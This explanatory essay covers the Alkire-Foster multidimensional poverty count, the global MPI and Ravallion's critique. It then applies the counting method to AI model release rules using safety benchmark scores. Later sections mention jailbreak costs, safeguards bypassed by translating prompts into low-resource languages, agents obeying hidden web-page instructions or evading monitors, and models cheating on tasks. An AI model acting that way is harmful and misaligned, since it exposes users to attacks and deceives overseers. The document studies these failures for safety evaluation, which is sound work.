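H and M0 depend only on whether each achievement is below its minimum, so ordered categories are enough. Suppose a survey asks people to rate their health as poor, fair, good, very good or excellent, and the minimum is "good". An analyst can number the answers 1 to 5, or 1, 2, 10, 11 and 12, and the same people will be below the minimum. Averages can change with the numbering, as the example of OpenAI's High and Critical levels showed. M1 and M2 can change too, because a person in fair health has a gap of one third with the first set of numbers and 0.8 with the second.

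A country's M0 is exactly the average of the M0 values of its regions, weighted by population. The same is true if the country is divided by ethnic group or age group instead.

The split by dimension is more limited. Let Hⱼ be the share of the population who are both poor and deprived in dimension j. With equal weights, M0 is the average of the Hⱼ values. In the example, these are 0.5 for income, 0.5 for schooling, 0.25 for food and 0 for water, which average 0.3125. But each Hⱼ depends on who is poor, which depends on all the dimensions. When Ana's income falls, the figure for water rises from 0 to 0.25, although nobody's water supply has changed. Alkire and Foster therefore describe this breakdown as applying once the poor have been identified, and don't claim that it shows how much each dimension causes poverty.

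### Unequal weights

If some deprivations matter more than others, each dimension gets a weight wⱼ, and cᵢ becomes the sum of the weights of the dimensions in which person i is deprived. In the original paper the weights add up to d, so if they are equal, each is 1 and cᵢ is an ordinary count. In the textbook they add up to 1, so cᵢ is a share of the total weight. A person deprived in two dimensions with weights of 25% and 10% has a count of 35%.

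Weights and the count cutoff together determine which combinations of deprivations make someone poor. In one example from Alkire and Foster, one dimension has half the total weight and the rest split the other half equally. With a count cutoff of half, a person is poor if deprived in the first dimension alone or in all the others. If the cutoff is slightly higher, the first dimension alone is no longer enough, and the person must also be deprived in at least one other.

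These weights set fewer trade-offs than the weights in an average, because a weighted count changes only when an achievement crosses a minimum. As the textbook's chapter *The Alkire-Foster Counting Methodology* points out, they don't set a trade-off between every possible pair of achievement levels.

### Poverty in the United States with k = 2

Alkire and Foster tried the method on 45,884 adults from the 2004 National Health Interview Survey, using four equally weighted dimensions. An adult was deprived in income if their household was below the official poverty line, in health if they rated their own health fair or poor, in health insurance if they had none, and in schooling if they had no high school diploma. Alkire and Foster counted adults with at least two deprivations as poor.

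| Group | Share of sample | Below income line | H | M0 | Share of income-poor | Share of those poor at k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 19.8% | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.229 | 37.5% | 46.6% |
| African-American | 12.5% | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.122 | 20.0% | 16.0% |
| White | 63.6% | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.050 | 39.1% | 34.4% |
| Other | 4.1% | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.067 | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| All | 100% | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 100% | 100% |

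Measured by income alone, poverty rates were fairly similar for Hispanic adults (23%) and African-American adults (19%). The rates were much further apart under dual-cutoff counting, at 39% and 21%. Alkire and Foster suggested testing whether such differences were statistically significant but reported no test. Chance is very unlikely to explain a gap of that size, because each group included thousands of adults.

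The gap came largely from health insurance and schooling. Among Hispanic adults, 27.4% were both poor and uninsured, compared with 9.5% of African-American adults. The shares who were both poor and without a diploma were 32.4% and 13.8%, respectively. Income accounted for only 21.8% of Hispanic M0, compared with 29.1% of African-American M0.

The count also excluded some people below the income line. About 19% of African-American adults were below the line, but only 14.2% were below it and had a second deprivation, so about a quarter of the income-poor in this group did not count as poor. The proportion was about one in eight among Hispanic adults and about a third among white adults. This is an improvement only if someone with a very low income but good health, insurance and a diploma is not poor, and the method leaves that judgment to whoever sets k.

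M0 adds little to H in this example. Dividing M0 by H gives an A between about 0.55 and 0.6 in each of the three largest groups, close to 0.5, the lowest value possible with k = 2 and four dimensions. Most poor adults in every group had just two deprivations, so the groups rank the same on both measures. Their ranking by M0 is also the same at every other value of k.

### The objection to adding up first

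An analyst could instead combine each person's achievements into one number and compare it with a single cutoff. Income poverty lines work roughly this way, with market prices as the weights. Alkire and Foster object that adding achievements first lets one offset another, regardless of whether the person meets the minimum for each.

Suppose the analyst divides each person's achievements in the invented population by the minimums, averages the results, and classes anyone with an average below 1 as poor. At first this agrees with the count, because Ben averages 0.81, Carla averages 0.76, and the other two are above 1. Then Carla's water supply doubles to 100 litres, which raises her average to 1.01, so she is no longer classed as poor. But she already had enough water, and she still has too little income, schooling and food.

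Alkire and Foster's objection applies when each dimension matters for its own sake, so that a shortfall in any of them is bad in itself. If only the total mattered, Carla's extra water would be a real gain, and the count would be wrong to ignore it. Alkire and Foster also give practical reasons against using prices as weights. Markets for some dimensions are missing or work badly, people may not be able to use income to meet basic needs, and the price of something may not match how much it improves a person's life. Many surveys provide only ordered categories, which are another obstacle to adding up.

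### The global Multidimensional Poverty Index

The best-known use of the method is the global Multidimensional Poverty Index (MPI), which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) publishes with a research group at Oxford led by Alkire. It has ten indicators in three equally weighted areas. UNDP's *2026 Global Multidimensional Poverty Index* (2026) defines the indicators and their weights, and GlobeChart's *Multidimensional Poverty Index* gives the 2025 definitions for housing and assets.

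| Indicator | A household is deprived if | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Nutrition | any child, or adult under 70, with nutritional data is undernourished | 1/6 |
| Child mortality | a child under 18 in the family has died in the past five years | 1/6 |
| Years of schooling | nobody of the relevant age has completed six years | 1/6 |
| School attendance | a child is out of school before the age for finishing class eight | 1/6 |
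| Cooking fuel | it cooks with dung, wood, charcoal or coal | 1/18 |
| Sanitation | its toilet is not of an improved type, or other households share it | 1/18 |
| Drinking water | it has no improved source, or the source is at least 30 minutes' walk there and back | 1/18 |
| Electricity | it has none | 1/18 |
| Housing | the floor, walls or roof are of inadequate material | 1/18 |
| Assets | it has no car or truck and at most one of eight items such as a radio, bicycle or refrigerator | 1/18 |

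Everyone in a household gets the same result, so one undernourished child makes the whole family deprived in nutrition. People are poor if their household's deprivations have a total weight of at least one third. Being deprived in two of the four health and education indicators is enough, and so is being deprived in one of those four and three of the other six. A household with no deprivation in health or education is poor only if it is deprived in all six of the other indicators.

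By this rule, 1.2 billion of the 6.3 billion people in 108 countries (18.9%) are poor. In sub-Saharan Africa, 51.4% are. UNDP's *Global Multidimensional Poverty Rises for First Time Since 2010* (2026) reports that the number of poor people rose by 51.5 million on a like-for-like basis, the first increase since the index began. Some of the increase is due to population growth. In the 95 countries without new surveys, updated population estimates alone added 15.8 million people to the count. In Angola and Zambia, the poor became a smaller share of the population but still grew in number.

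The index and the income line often give different poverty rates for the same country. *Beyond a single metric* (Alkire, Nogales and Ouagague, 2026) compares the 1.2 billion people counted as poor by the index with the 971 million people in the same countries who live on less than $3 a day. The two rates are within ten percentage points of each other in only 12 of 40 sub-Saharan countries. The index rate is 12 to 54 points higher in 16 countries, and the income rate is 10 to 39 points higher in the remaining 12.

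### Ravallion's criticism and the reply

Martin Ravallion, who had calculated the price of a year of life in the Human Development Index, made a similar case against the MPI when it came out. In a 2010 guest blog for Oxfam, he wrote that the index added up "apples and oranges" whose relative price was unknown. A measure based on household consumption can use market prices as weights, which are the right weights under certain conditions according to economic theory. No such theory exists for the MPI, so its designers had to choose the weights themselves.

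His most striking example was that the MPI gives the death of a child the same weight as a dirt floor, cooking with wood and owning almost none of the listed assets combined. This is still true of the 2026 weights, which are one sixth for a child's death and one eighteenth for each of the other three.

He also objected on practical grounds. The method needs every indicator for the same household, so all the data must come from one survey, even when much better data on nutrition or schooling exist elsewhere. He preferred to measure each kind of poverty separately, using the best source available.

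Ravallion developed the criticism the following year in *On multidimensional indices of poverty* (2011). He doubted that any single index could be enough and argued for a credible set of indices. He also objected to adding up deprivations using weights chosen by an analyst when prices could be used to add up achievements. Where weights were needed, he wanted them to reflect what well-informed poor people would choose, as far as possible.

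Alkire, Foster and Santos (2011) replied in a short note, *Where did identification go?*, and described the MPI as a complement to existing methods. The "identification" in the title is the step of deciding who is poor. This step separates the two camps, and an account of poverty measurement that discusses only how to add things up leaves it out.

The identification step is a good reason to use dual-cutoff counting rather than separate measures for each dimension, because it shows whether the same people have several deprivations. Suppose two villages each have four people, and deprivation is measured in four dimensions. In the first village, each person is deprived in one dimension, a different one each time. In the second, one person is deprived in all four and the others in none. Separate measures give identical results, with a 25% deprivation rate in every dimension. If a person counts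 as poor when deprived in at least two dimensions (k = 2), nobody in the first village is poor and one person in the second is. Only data on the same people can reveal this difference, so getting that information means accepting the restriction to one survey.

Identification stops a surplus from offsetting a deprivation, but it doesn't answer the point about the child, because any weighted count still treats some sets of deprivations as equivalent. If one household has lost a child and an otherwise identical household has the dirt floor, the wood fire and the missing assets, either both count as poor or neither does. A household whose only deprivation is a child's death doesn't count as poor. Alkire and Foster had already accepted in 2009 that weights are value judgements and should be open to public scrutiny. That openness makes the trade-off easier to challenge but doesn't remove it from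 the index.

Institutions have moved towards using several measures. The World Bank, Ravallion's former employer, now publishes a Multidimensional Poverty Measure that combines the $3 line with education and access to basic infrastructure. *April 2026 Update to the Multidimensional Poverty Measure* (Lara Ibarra, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents its eleventh edition, which covers 100 economies. Alkire, Nogales and Ouagague recommend reporting income poverty and multidimensional poverty side by side, each with a global and a national definition. This is fairly close to the set of indices Ravallion asked for, although he would probably still object to the weights in the two multidimensional ones.

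### Measuring depth with ordered categories

M1 and M2 have rarely been used in practice because most poverty indicators are ordered categories, and a gap calculated from category numbers means nothing. Tavares (2026), in *Measuring the depth of multidimensional poverty with ordinal data*, proposes measuring depth by a person's position in the population instead. The depth of a deprivation is then the share of people who do better on that indicator, divided by the same share for the worst-off person.

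Suppose 10% of people have no toilet, 20% have a basic latrine, 20% share a good toilet and 50% have a good toilet of their own, and only the last group meets the minimum. For people with no toilet, 90% of the population does better, so their depth is 90/90, or 1. People with a latrine have a depth of 70/90, or 0.78, and people who share have a depth of 50/90, or 0.56. The calculation uses only the order of the categories.

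A person's depth then depends on other people's circumstances. If half of those who share toilets get their own, the depth for those still sharing rises from 0.56 to 0.67, even though their toilets haven't changed. Tavares recommends keeping the reference population fixed, or pooling the populations, when comparing places or years. People in the worst category that occurs always have a depth of 1, however bad that category is. An indicator with only two categories gives no information about depth.

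Tavares used administrative data from Brazil and found that people with few deprivations can still have deep ones, which a count alone would miss. The proposal changes how analysts measure the poor but not how they identify them. With k = 2, Ana would still be left out of the data, even if she had only five litres of water a day.

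## Applying the count to AI models

Dual-cutoff counting was built for populations, but a release decision concerns a single model, so anyone who borrows the method has to decide what to count instead of people. Choosing this unit is the first of twelve steps in *Technical introduction to the AF Method*, a guide from OPHI, the Oxford group behind the global MPI. The unit is usually an individual or a household, but OPHI also allows a school, clinic, firm or district.

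### What takes the place of the person

The simplest choice is to treat the model itself as the person in the count. The alternative is to divide the model's use into settings, such as languages, user groups or kinds of deployment, and treat each setting as a person.

| Poverty measurement | The unit is one model | The units are settings |
|---|---|---|
| Person | The model | One language, user group or kind of deployment |
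| Achievement | Score on a hazard | Score on that hazard in that setting |
| Poor | Not safe enough to release | Not safe enough in that setting |
| H | 0 or 1 | Share of settings where the model is not safe enough |
| A | Share of minimums missed | Average share of minimums missed in those settings |

With one model, H can only be 0 or 1. The two cutoffs alone determine the yes-or-no verdict, and M0 adds nothing to it. When the model is assessed across many settings, M0 also reflects how widely it fails and how many hazards are involved where it does.

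Nobody appears to have published an application of the Alkire-Foster method to AI models. The nearest precedent is *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, from the research group FAR.AI, which applies two cutoffs, 60% accuracy on a chemistry test and 20% compliance with harmful requests, to four older models, including OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. FAR.AI calls both figures arbitrary and uses them to show how ability and compliance interact. It sets no cutoff for the number of failures. The all-failures rule would make sense for these two dimensions, because a model helps a poisoner only if it can do the chemistry and complies with the request. The rule doesn't suit separate hazards, since any one of them can do harm by itself.

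The index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), launched on 1 December 2026, averages scores instead of counting failures. It combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless ones that it answers, giving refusals more weight. Without the harmless requests, a model that refused everything would get the top score. A company that counts failures could set a minimum for harmless requests too. The any-failure rule would then block such a model, but a cutoff of two failures would let it through because it fails only one minimum.

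### Six models on five tests

Real scores show how much the count of failures depends on the cutoffs. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, published results that it retrieved on 3 November 2025 from HELM Safety, a set of five tests from Stanford University. Newer models have overtaken all six in the table, so the scores are useful for illustrating the arithmetic but not for judging current products.

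HarmBench measures resistance to harmful requests, including jailbreaks, while SimpleSafetyTests consists of undisguised dangerous requests. BBQ measures social bias. Anthropic Red Team uses attacks that people wrote against a chatbot, and XSTest tests whether a model can tell dangerous questions from harmless ones that sound similar.

| Model | HarmBench | SimpleSafetyTests | BBQ | Anthropic Red Team | XSTest | Average |
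|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Grok-4 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.84 |

A company that requires an average of 0.90 blocks R1 and Grok-4. If it instead sets every minimum at 0.90 and uses the any-failure rule, it also blocks Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. With the same minimums and k = 2, it blocks no models, because all four failures are on HarmBench and no model fails a second test. HarmBench scores range from 0.40 to 0.98, whereas every score on the other four tests is at least 0.92.

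With minimums of 0.95, the easier tests also produce failures. Claude Sonnet 4.5 now fails HarmBench, Llama 4 Maverick fails HarmBench and BBQ, and Grok-4 fails three tests.

| Rule | Models blocked | H | A | M0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of at least 0.90 | R1, Grok-4 | | | |
| Minimums 0.90, k = 1 | Gemini, Llama, R1, Grok-4 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Minimums 0.90, k = 2 | None | 0 | | 0 |
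| Minimums 0.95, k = 1 | All except GPT-5 | 0.83 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Minimums 0.95, k = 2 | Llama, Grok-4 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.17 |

The six models are the population. In the last row, the company blocks two of the six, so H is 0.33. Those two miss five of the ten minimums they have between them, so A is 0.5, and M0 is five failures out of a possible thirty. A regulator could track these figures to see whether the models on the market were getting safer, but they don't help anyone decide about a particular model.

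On these six models, requiring an average of at least 0.95 blocks the same four as the any-failure rule with minimums of 0.90. This agreement is a coincidence of the data, because a model with 0.75 on HarmBench and perfect scores elsewhere would average 0.95 and pass, but the any-failure rule would block it.

The institute's table also lists GLM-4.6 and Qwen3-Max, which had no HELM results. Poverty analysts can drop a household with missing answers from the sample, but a company that drops an untested hazard from the count has in effect passed the model on that hazard. A release rule should therefore treat a missing result as a failure.

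### Forgiving one failure of any size

In the last row of the table, with minimums of 0.95 and k = 2, the company blocks Llama 4 Maverick and releases R1, even though Llama scores higher on four of the five tests, including by 0.19 on HarmBench. Llama is behind only on BBQ, where it misses the minimum by 0.02, and this second failure blocks it. R1 is released despite scoring 0.47 on HarmBench because it fails no other test. R1's release also depends on rounding, since a true XSTest score of 0.949 would appear as 0.95 but fall below the minimum.

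The counting company would still release R1 if it scored zero on HarmBench, but the averaging company would not. With five equally weighted tests and a pass mark of 0.90, a model that scores below 0.50 on any test can't pass, even with perfect scores on the other four. An average limits the total points a model can lose, while a count limits how many tests it can fail but not how badly it can fail them.

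A count cutoff above one therefore allows compensation too. Suppose the cutoff k is two or more, and the company blocks a model with exactly k failures. If the developer then raises one failing score to its minimum and changes nothing else, the company releases the model, even though its other failing scores are as far below their minimums as before. A better result on one hazard has made up for a bad result on another. This is impossible with k = 1, because a model with any remaining failure stays blocked. So if all the weights are equal, only the any-failure rule prevents compensation.

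This is consistent with what Alkire and Foster call deprivation focus, because that property concerns only points above a minimum. R1 would gain nothing if its BBQ score rose from 0.97 to 1.00. But the company would block R1 if the score fell to 0.94, so passing BBQ makes up for the failure on HarmBench.

Measuring depth with M1 doesn't solve the problem, because censoring at k = 2 has already set every entry in R1's row to zero. Claude Sonnet 4.5's row is also set to zero, so neither model adds anything to M1, even though R1 misses the HarmBench minimum by 0.48 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by only 0.03.

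If one model scores at least as well as another on every test, a count of failures can't rank it as less safe, because raising a score can remove a failure but never add one. Every pair of the three models in the table, which Gray Swan tested in November 2026, meets this condition. The scores are percentages, and higher scores are safer.

| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse | Cheating on tasks | Average |
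|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.6 | 97.1 | 99.2 | 98.3 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.7 | 96.7 | 98.9 | 97.8 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 94.3 | 93.8 | 92.0 | 93.4 |

The rules can differ only in where they set the cutoff for release. If the minimums and the pass mark for the average are all 95, every rule blocks Gemini 4 Neon and releases the other two models. At 97, the any-failure rule also blocks GPT-6.2 Sol because it misses the biological minimum by 0.3 points, while the k = 2 and average rules release it. At 93, Neon fails only on cheating, so the any-failure rule blocks it and the other two rules release it.

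### Giving one hazard a veto

A company may be willing to accept a failure on social bias but not one on biological weapons. It can reflect this in the weights, because a failure on any hazard with a weight of at least k is enough to block the model.

Alkire and Foster's nested weights give one dimension half the total weight, so when k is also half, failing that dimension alone is enough to fail overall. As a release rule, this is strict about the critical hazard and very lenient about the rest. With five hazards, a model could fail three of the other four and still pass.

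The company can choose better weights by setting k at 1 and giving a critical hazard a weight of 1, so that failing it alone blocks the model. If the other hazards get 1/2 each, any two failures among them block the model, and if they get 1/3 each, it takes three. These weights add up to more than one, but dividing them and k by their sum makes them add up to one without changing any verdict.

Suppose the company gives HarmBench a weight of 1 and a minimum of 0.90, and gives each of the other tests a weight of 1/2 and a minimum of 0.97. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fails only XSTest, with 0.96, so its total is 1/2 and the company releases it. The any-failure rule would have blocked it for falling 0.01 short. GPT-5 has no failures. The other four models fail HarmBench, so the veto blocks them however well they do on the other tests.

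Good scores can still offset a failure on any hazard the veto doesn't cover. The company would accept a model that failed only BBQ, whether it scored 0.96 or zero. OPHI notes that analysts can use several sets of minimums to separate the deprived from the extremely deprived, which suggests a way to limit this. A company could combine minimums of 0.95 and k = 2 with a rule that blocks any model scoring below 0.60 on any benchmark. It would then block R1 as well as Llama 4 Maverick and Grok-4, though Gemini 2.5 Pro would still pass with 0.65 on HarmBench.

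Changing "at least" to "more than" can accidentally remove a veto. Alkire and Foster's rule makes a unit poor if its total is at least k. *Estimating multidimensional poverty under incomplete data in North Macedonia* (2026) instead requires the total to be more than k, which is one third in that paper. Under the second rule, the critical dimension in the nested example would lose its veto, because its weight equals k.

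The North Macedonian index also shows how dividing a domain into more indicators reduces the weight of each. It gives half the total weight to six geographic indicators and half to seven socio-economic ones, so each indicator has a weight of 1/12 or 1/14. Any five deprivations add up to more than a third of the total weight, and no four do. Despite the unequal weights, the index therefore identifies the same households as poor as an unweighted count with k = 5 would.

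An AI company could make the same mistake by giving biological weapons half the total weight and then splitting it among six tests. Each test would carry one twelfth of the total, so with k at one third, a model that passed everything else would have to fail four of the six to be blocked. To keep the veto, the company has to decide whether the model fails on biological weapons as a whole, for instance by applying the any-failure rule to the six tests, and then assign the full weight to that one result.

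### Languages and tasks as units

Treating a model as one unit hides differences in safety between groups of users. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) compared the safety of models' responses to the same prompts in 12 South Asian languages and found that the verdicts agreed across languages only 12.8% of the time. If agreement means the same verdict in all 12, this could happen even if each language independently departed from the usual verdict only about one time in six, though that would still be a large difference for its speakers.

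*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) reports that 22 model configurations were more vulnerable in English than in languages with little training data. A company can't assume that a model is at least as safe in other languages as in the one tested, so it has to test each language.

Safety institutes and other government bodies have already collected the kind of data that M0 needs. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise that tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages on five kinds of harm: privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking. The results would give each model a grid of fifty cells, one for each combination of language and harm. Protection was weakest against jailbreaks, and results in other languages were within about 10 to 15%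 of those in English.

The exercise reported the rate of acceptable responses and did not count failures. A count would also have had gaps, because some languages had only partial translations of the test prompts. Most results came from a single run with few people checking the answers. Even so, the pattern suggests that setting k above 1 could hide a widespread failure. A model that missed only the jailbreak minimum, but missed it in all ten languages, would have an M0 of 0.2 with k = 1 and zero with k = 2.

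An analyst who uses languages as units must also decide how much weight to give each one. For example, a hypothetical model faces five hazards in five languages.

| Language | Share of users | Minimums missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0 |
| 2 | 15% | 1 |
| 3 | 15% | 2 |
| 4 | 5% | 3 |
| 5 | 5% | 4 |

With k = 2, the model is not safe enough in three of the five languages, and M0 is 0.36 if every language counts equally. If each language counts in proportion to its users, H falls to 0.25 and M0 to 0.13. Both versions are valid, but the weighted one describes the experience of a typical user, and the users of Language 5, where the model misses four of the five minimums, barely affect it.

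M0 is therefore an average too, taken over settings, and a company that released any model with an M0 below 0.15 would let good results for most users make up for bad ones for a few. To avoid this, it could require the model to be safe enough in every setting, or release it only in the settings where it is. Limiting the release is practical for separate products, such as a coding tool and a companion chatbot, but much harder for languages, since anyone with access to the model can type in any of them.

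Tasks can also be units. Gray Swan's cheating rate is a mean over 25 scenarios, so Gemini 4 Neon's 8.0% could come from cheating in 8% of runs in every scenario, or from cheating in every run of two scenarios and never in the other 23. With a minimum of 90 in each scenario, H would be zero in the first case and 0.08 in the second. The difference would matter to a customer whose work resembled one of those two scenarios.

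### A gate that attackers probe

*Poverty Mapping* (2026), a review of methods for locating poverty, describes the MPI as a way to identify who is poor, where they live and which deprivations contribute most to poverty, so that governments can target their programmes. A count cutoff above one suits this purpose, because a government that can't afford to help everyone has little use for a rule that labels most of the population poor.

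Release decisions don't ration anything in this way. If a company tests six models and five fail, it can hold back all five and repair them. Delay has drawbacks, and a rule that blocked every model forever would be useless, but the company doesn't need to identify the worst of the five. One of Alkire and Foster's objections to the any-failure rule does apply to AI models. They point out that a single deprivation may reflect something other than poverty. Similarly, a single failure may reflect a faulty or noisy test.

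The bigger difference is that attackers look for an AI model's weakest safeguard, whereas nobody searches a population for a household without clean water in order to exploit it. When a company accepts one failure, it leaves open the route that attackers are most likely to find.

The same problem affects the choice between models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports FAR.AI's estimates of the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. An attacker could break Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each, but the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the test. With the four models as the population, H would be 0.5. But an attacker can choose a weak model, so the two strong ones protect no one while the weak ones are available.

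Whether a language should be a unit also depends on who gets hurt. If a chatbot gives bad advice about self-harm in Swahili, the victims are mostly Swahili speakers, so it makes sense to assess their safety separately. If it gives help with weapons in Swahili, the victims could be anywhere. For that hazard, Swahili is one more way to get past the safeguards, and the model's score should be the one from its weakest language.

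*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) illustrates how large the difference can be. It describes a test of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, with the same 75 harmful prompts in six languages. None drew an unsafe response in English, but five to eight did in each of the other five languages (Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog). The average rate of unsafe responses across the six languages was 7.8%. An attacker who tried each prompt in every language would have succeeded with at least eight of the 75 (11%), and with as many as 35 (47%) if no prompt worked in more than one language. The numbers are rough because one program translated the prompts and another judged the responses.

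M0 also leaves out the size of the population. By design, replacing every person in the data with ten identical people does not change it, so analysts can compare a small country with a large one. But size matters a great deal when deciding whether to release a model, because a model with a hundred million users may do a hundred thousand times as much harm as one with a thousand users and the same M0.

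The number of failures may mean less for models than for households. A family without clean water, schooling or enough food has three distinct problems, and each makes the others harder to bear. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* finds that models refuse different types of harmful request mainly through a shared mechanism. A model that fails three refusal tests may therefore have one fault counted three times. Failures of different kinds can still make each other worse. An agent that obeys instructions hidden in a web page is more dangerous if it can also evade its monitors, so a company has reason to be stricter about that combination than about either failure alone. This is a reason to block models with some pairs of small failures, but not to excuse a single large one.

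## Choosing the dimensions, the minimums and the count cutoff

Before a company can count failures, it has to decide which hazards to treat as separate and what minimum to set for each. It also has to decide how many failures are too many. All three choices affect whether the model is judged safe enough.

### Splitting and merging hazards

Suppose the averaging company replaces its single test on biological weapons with three. Biological weapons now make up three of seven scores instead of one of five, so their share of an equal-weight average rises from 20% to 43%, three times that of any other hazard. If Model A scores 40 on all three tests, its average falls from 85.2 to 72.3. Its number of failures rises from one to three, so a company that counts failures with k = 2 now blocks it.

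Here the split blocks a dangerous model only by luck. If the company had instead split cheating into three tests, it would have blocked a model that scored 69 on each, one point below the minimum, and still released Model A.

Under the any-failure rule, each extra test adds another chance of a false block. An exact copy of a test would change nothing, because one failure already blocks the model, but real tests are never exact copies. If a company defines k as a share of the tests, adding easy tests makes the rule more lenient. With k at 40%, two failures in five tests block a model, but if the company adds five easy tests, it takes four failures in ten.

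Merging scores by averaging them can hide failures. A model that scores 95, 95 and 40 on three sets of biological weapons prompts averages 77, which is above the minimum of 70. If the company uses the lowest of the three scores instead, the model fails the minimum, and the hazard still counts only once.

Goh and colleagues advise splitting a risk category only where the parts need different mitigations. In their list of risks for Singapore's government chatbots, they separated medical, legal and financial advice so they could skip tests that didn't apply, such as the medical test for a chatbot that teaches biology and has to be able to discuss medical content. For release decisions, it also makes sense to separate hazards that harm people in different ways, even if the same mitigation works for all of them.

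### Eight benchmarks and three factors

Statistics can help to show which tests overlap. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, analysed eight safety benchmarks on up to 192 models. Two of the four researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute. Their method comes from educational testing, and it gives the chance that model m responds safely to prompt j as

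P = σ(aⱼ(θₘ − bⱼ)).

Here θₘ is the model's underlying safety on that benchmark, bⱼ is the difficulty of the prompt, and aⱼ is how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. The function σ turns the result into a probability.

This gave each model one estimate of θ per benchmark. The researchers then took the 134 models with complete results and looked for factors, hidden quantities that would explain why the estimates rise and fall together. One factor explained 47% of the variance between models, two explained 69% and three 77%.

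| Factor | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB and, in reverse, OR-Bench-Hard |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC |

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench scores had a correlation of 0.89, so the two benchmarks largely measure the same thing. Both had correlations of about −0.7 with OR-Bench-Hard, on which models score higher for answering harmless requests that look harmful. In an equal-weight average of all eight benchmarks, a model that refuses more of everything tends to gain on three and lose on one. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that a model could raise its combined score by refusing more while becoming less useful.

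Counting has the same problem with overlapping tests. Each factor covers at least two benchmarks, so with k = 2 a single underlying weakness can block a model. With k = 3, only weak refusal is likely to block a model by itself. A model that refuses far too much could fail only OR-Bench-Hard and so pass under either cutoff.

These results don't establish that safety has three dimensions. The benchmarks test what chatbots say, and none of them measures hacking ability or how an agent behaves during a long task. The researchers could not clearly tell whether there were two factors or three, and they describe the factor names as summaries. Two tests can also be correlated because careful developers do well on both, even if the hazards are different. If scores for chemical and biological weapons had always moved together, a company that dropped one of the tests would miss the first model whose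 scores diverged.

Setting minimums also requires information that this kind of analysis discards. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed prompts on which every model got the same result, since those can't explain differences between models. But a company setting a minimum needs to know if every model complies with a dangerous request.

### Minimums from tolerable harm

In other industries, regulators often start by deciding how much harm is tolerable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should be no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable.

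An AI company could derive a minimum the same way. Let L be the harm it will tolerate in a year, N the number of times an incident could happen that year, and h the average harm per incident. The highest tolerable incident rate is L/(N × h). Take the agent that faces 100,000 prompt injections a year, with an average loss of $1,000 for each one that succeeds. If the company tolerates losses of $500,000 a year, at most 0.5% of the injections may succeed, so the minimum is 99.5. If use of the agent grows tenfold, the minimum rises to 99.95.

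A company that averages scores also needs N and h if it bases its weights on expected harm. If nobody can estimate them for biological weapons, a company that counts failures can't derive its minimum either. The company that counts is slightly better off because it can work on one hazard at a time.

*CENTRY* (2026) proposes a risk budget, which limits how much risk each component of an AI system may contribute. A company could instead divide a budget among hazards. If ten hazards each get a limit of 1, a model that passes the any-failure rule can't exceed a total of 10. With k = 2, the total has no limit, because the model may fail one hazard by any amount. But the any-failure rule also blocks models that are well within the budget, such as Model D, whose total is 2.0.

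AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes existing definitions as largely qualitative or based on capability. Ziosi and colleagues object that capability thresholds show that harm is possible but often leave out context, such as who might attack. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but sets no maximum acceptable probability for it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the framework 10% on a criterion that requires scenarios with probabilities.

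### Minimums from what people can do without the model

The risk a model adds is often easier to estimate than the total risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts with a scenario in which nobody uses a language model, and estimates each step from historical frequencies, case studies and expert advice. It then estimates how much risk the model would add. Uplift studies measure part of this added risk directly by comparing participants who use the model with participants who don't.

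*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. The same applies to uplift. A model that raises novices' success at a dangerous task from 2% to 6% triples their chances but adds only four successes per hundred attempts. A model that raises experts' success from 40% to 50% adds ten. A limit of "no more than double" would block the first model and allow the second, even though the second adds more successes.

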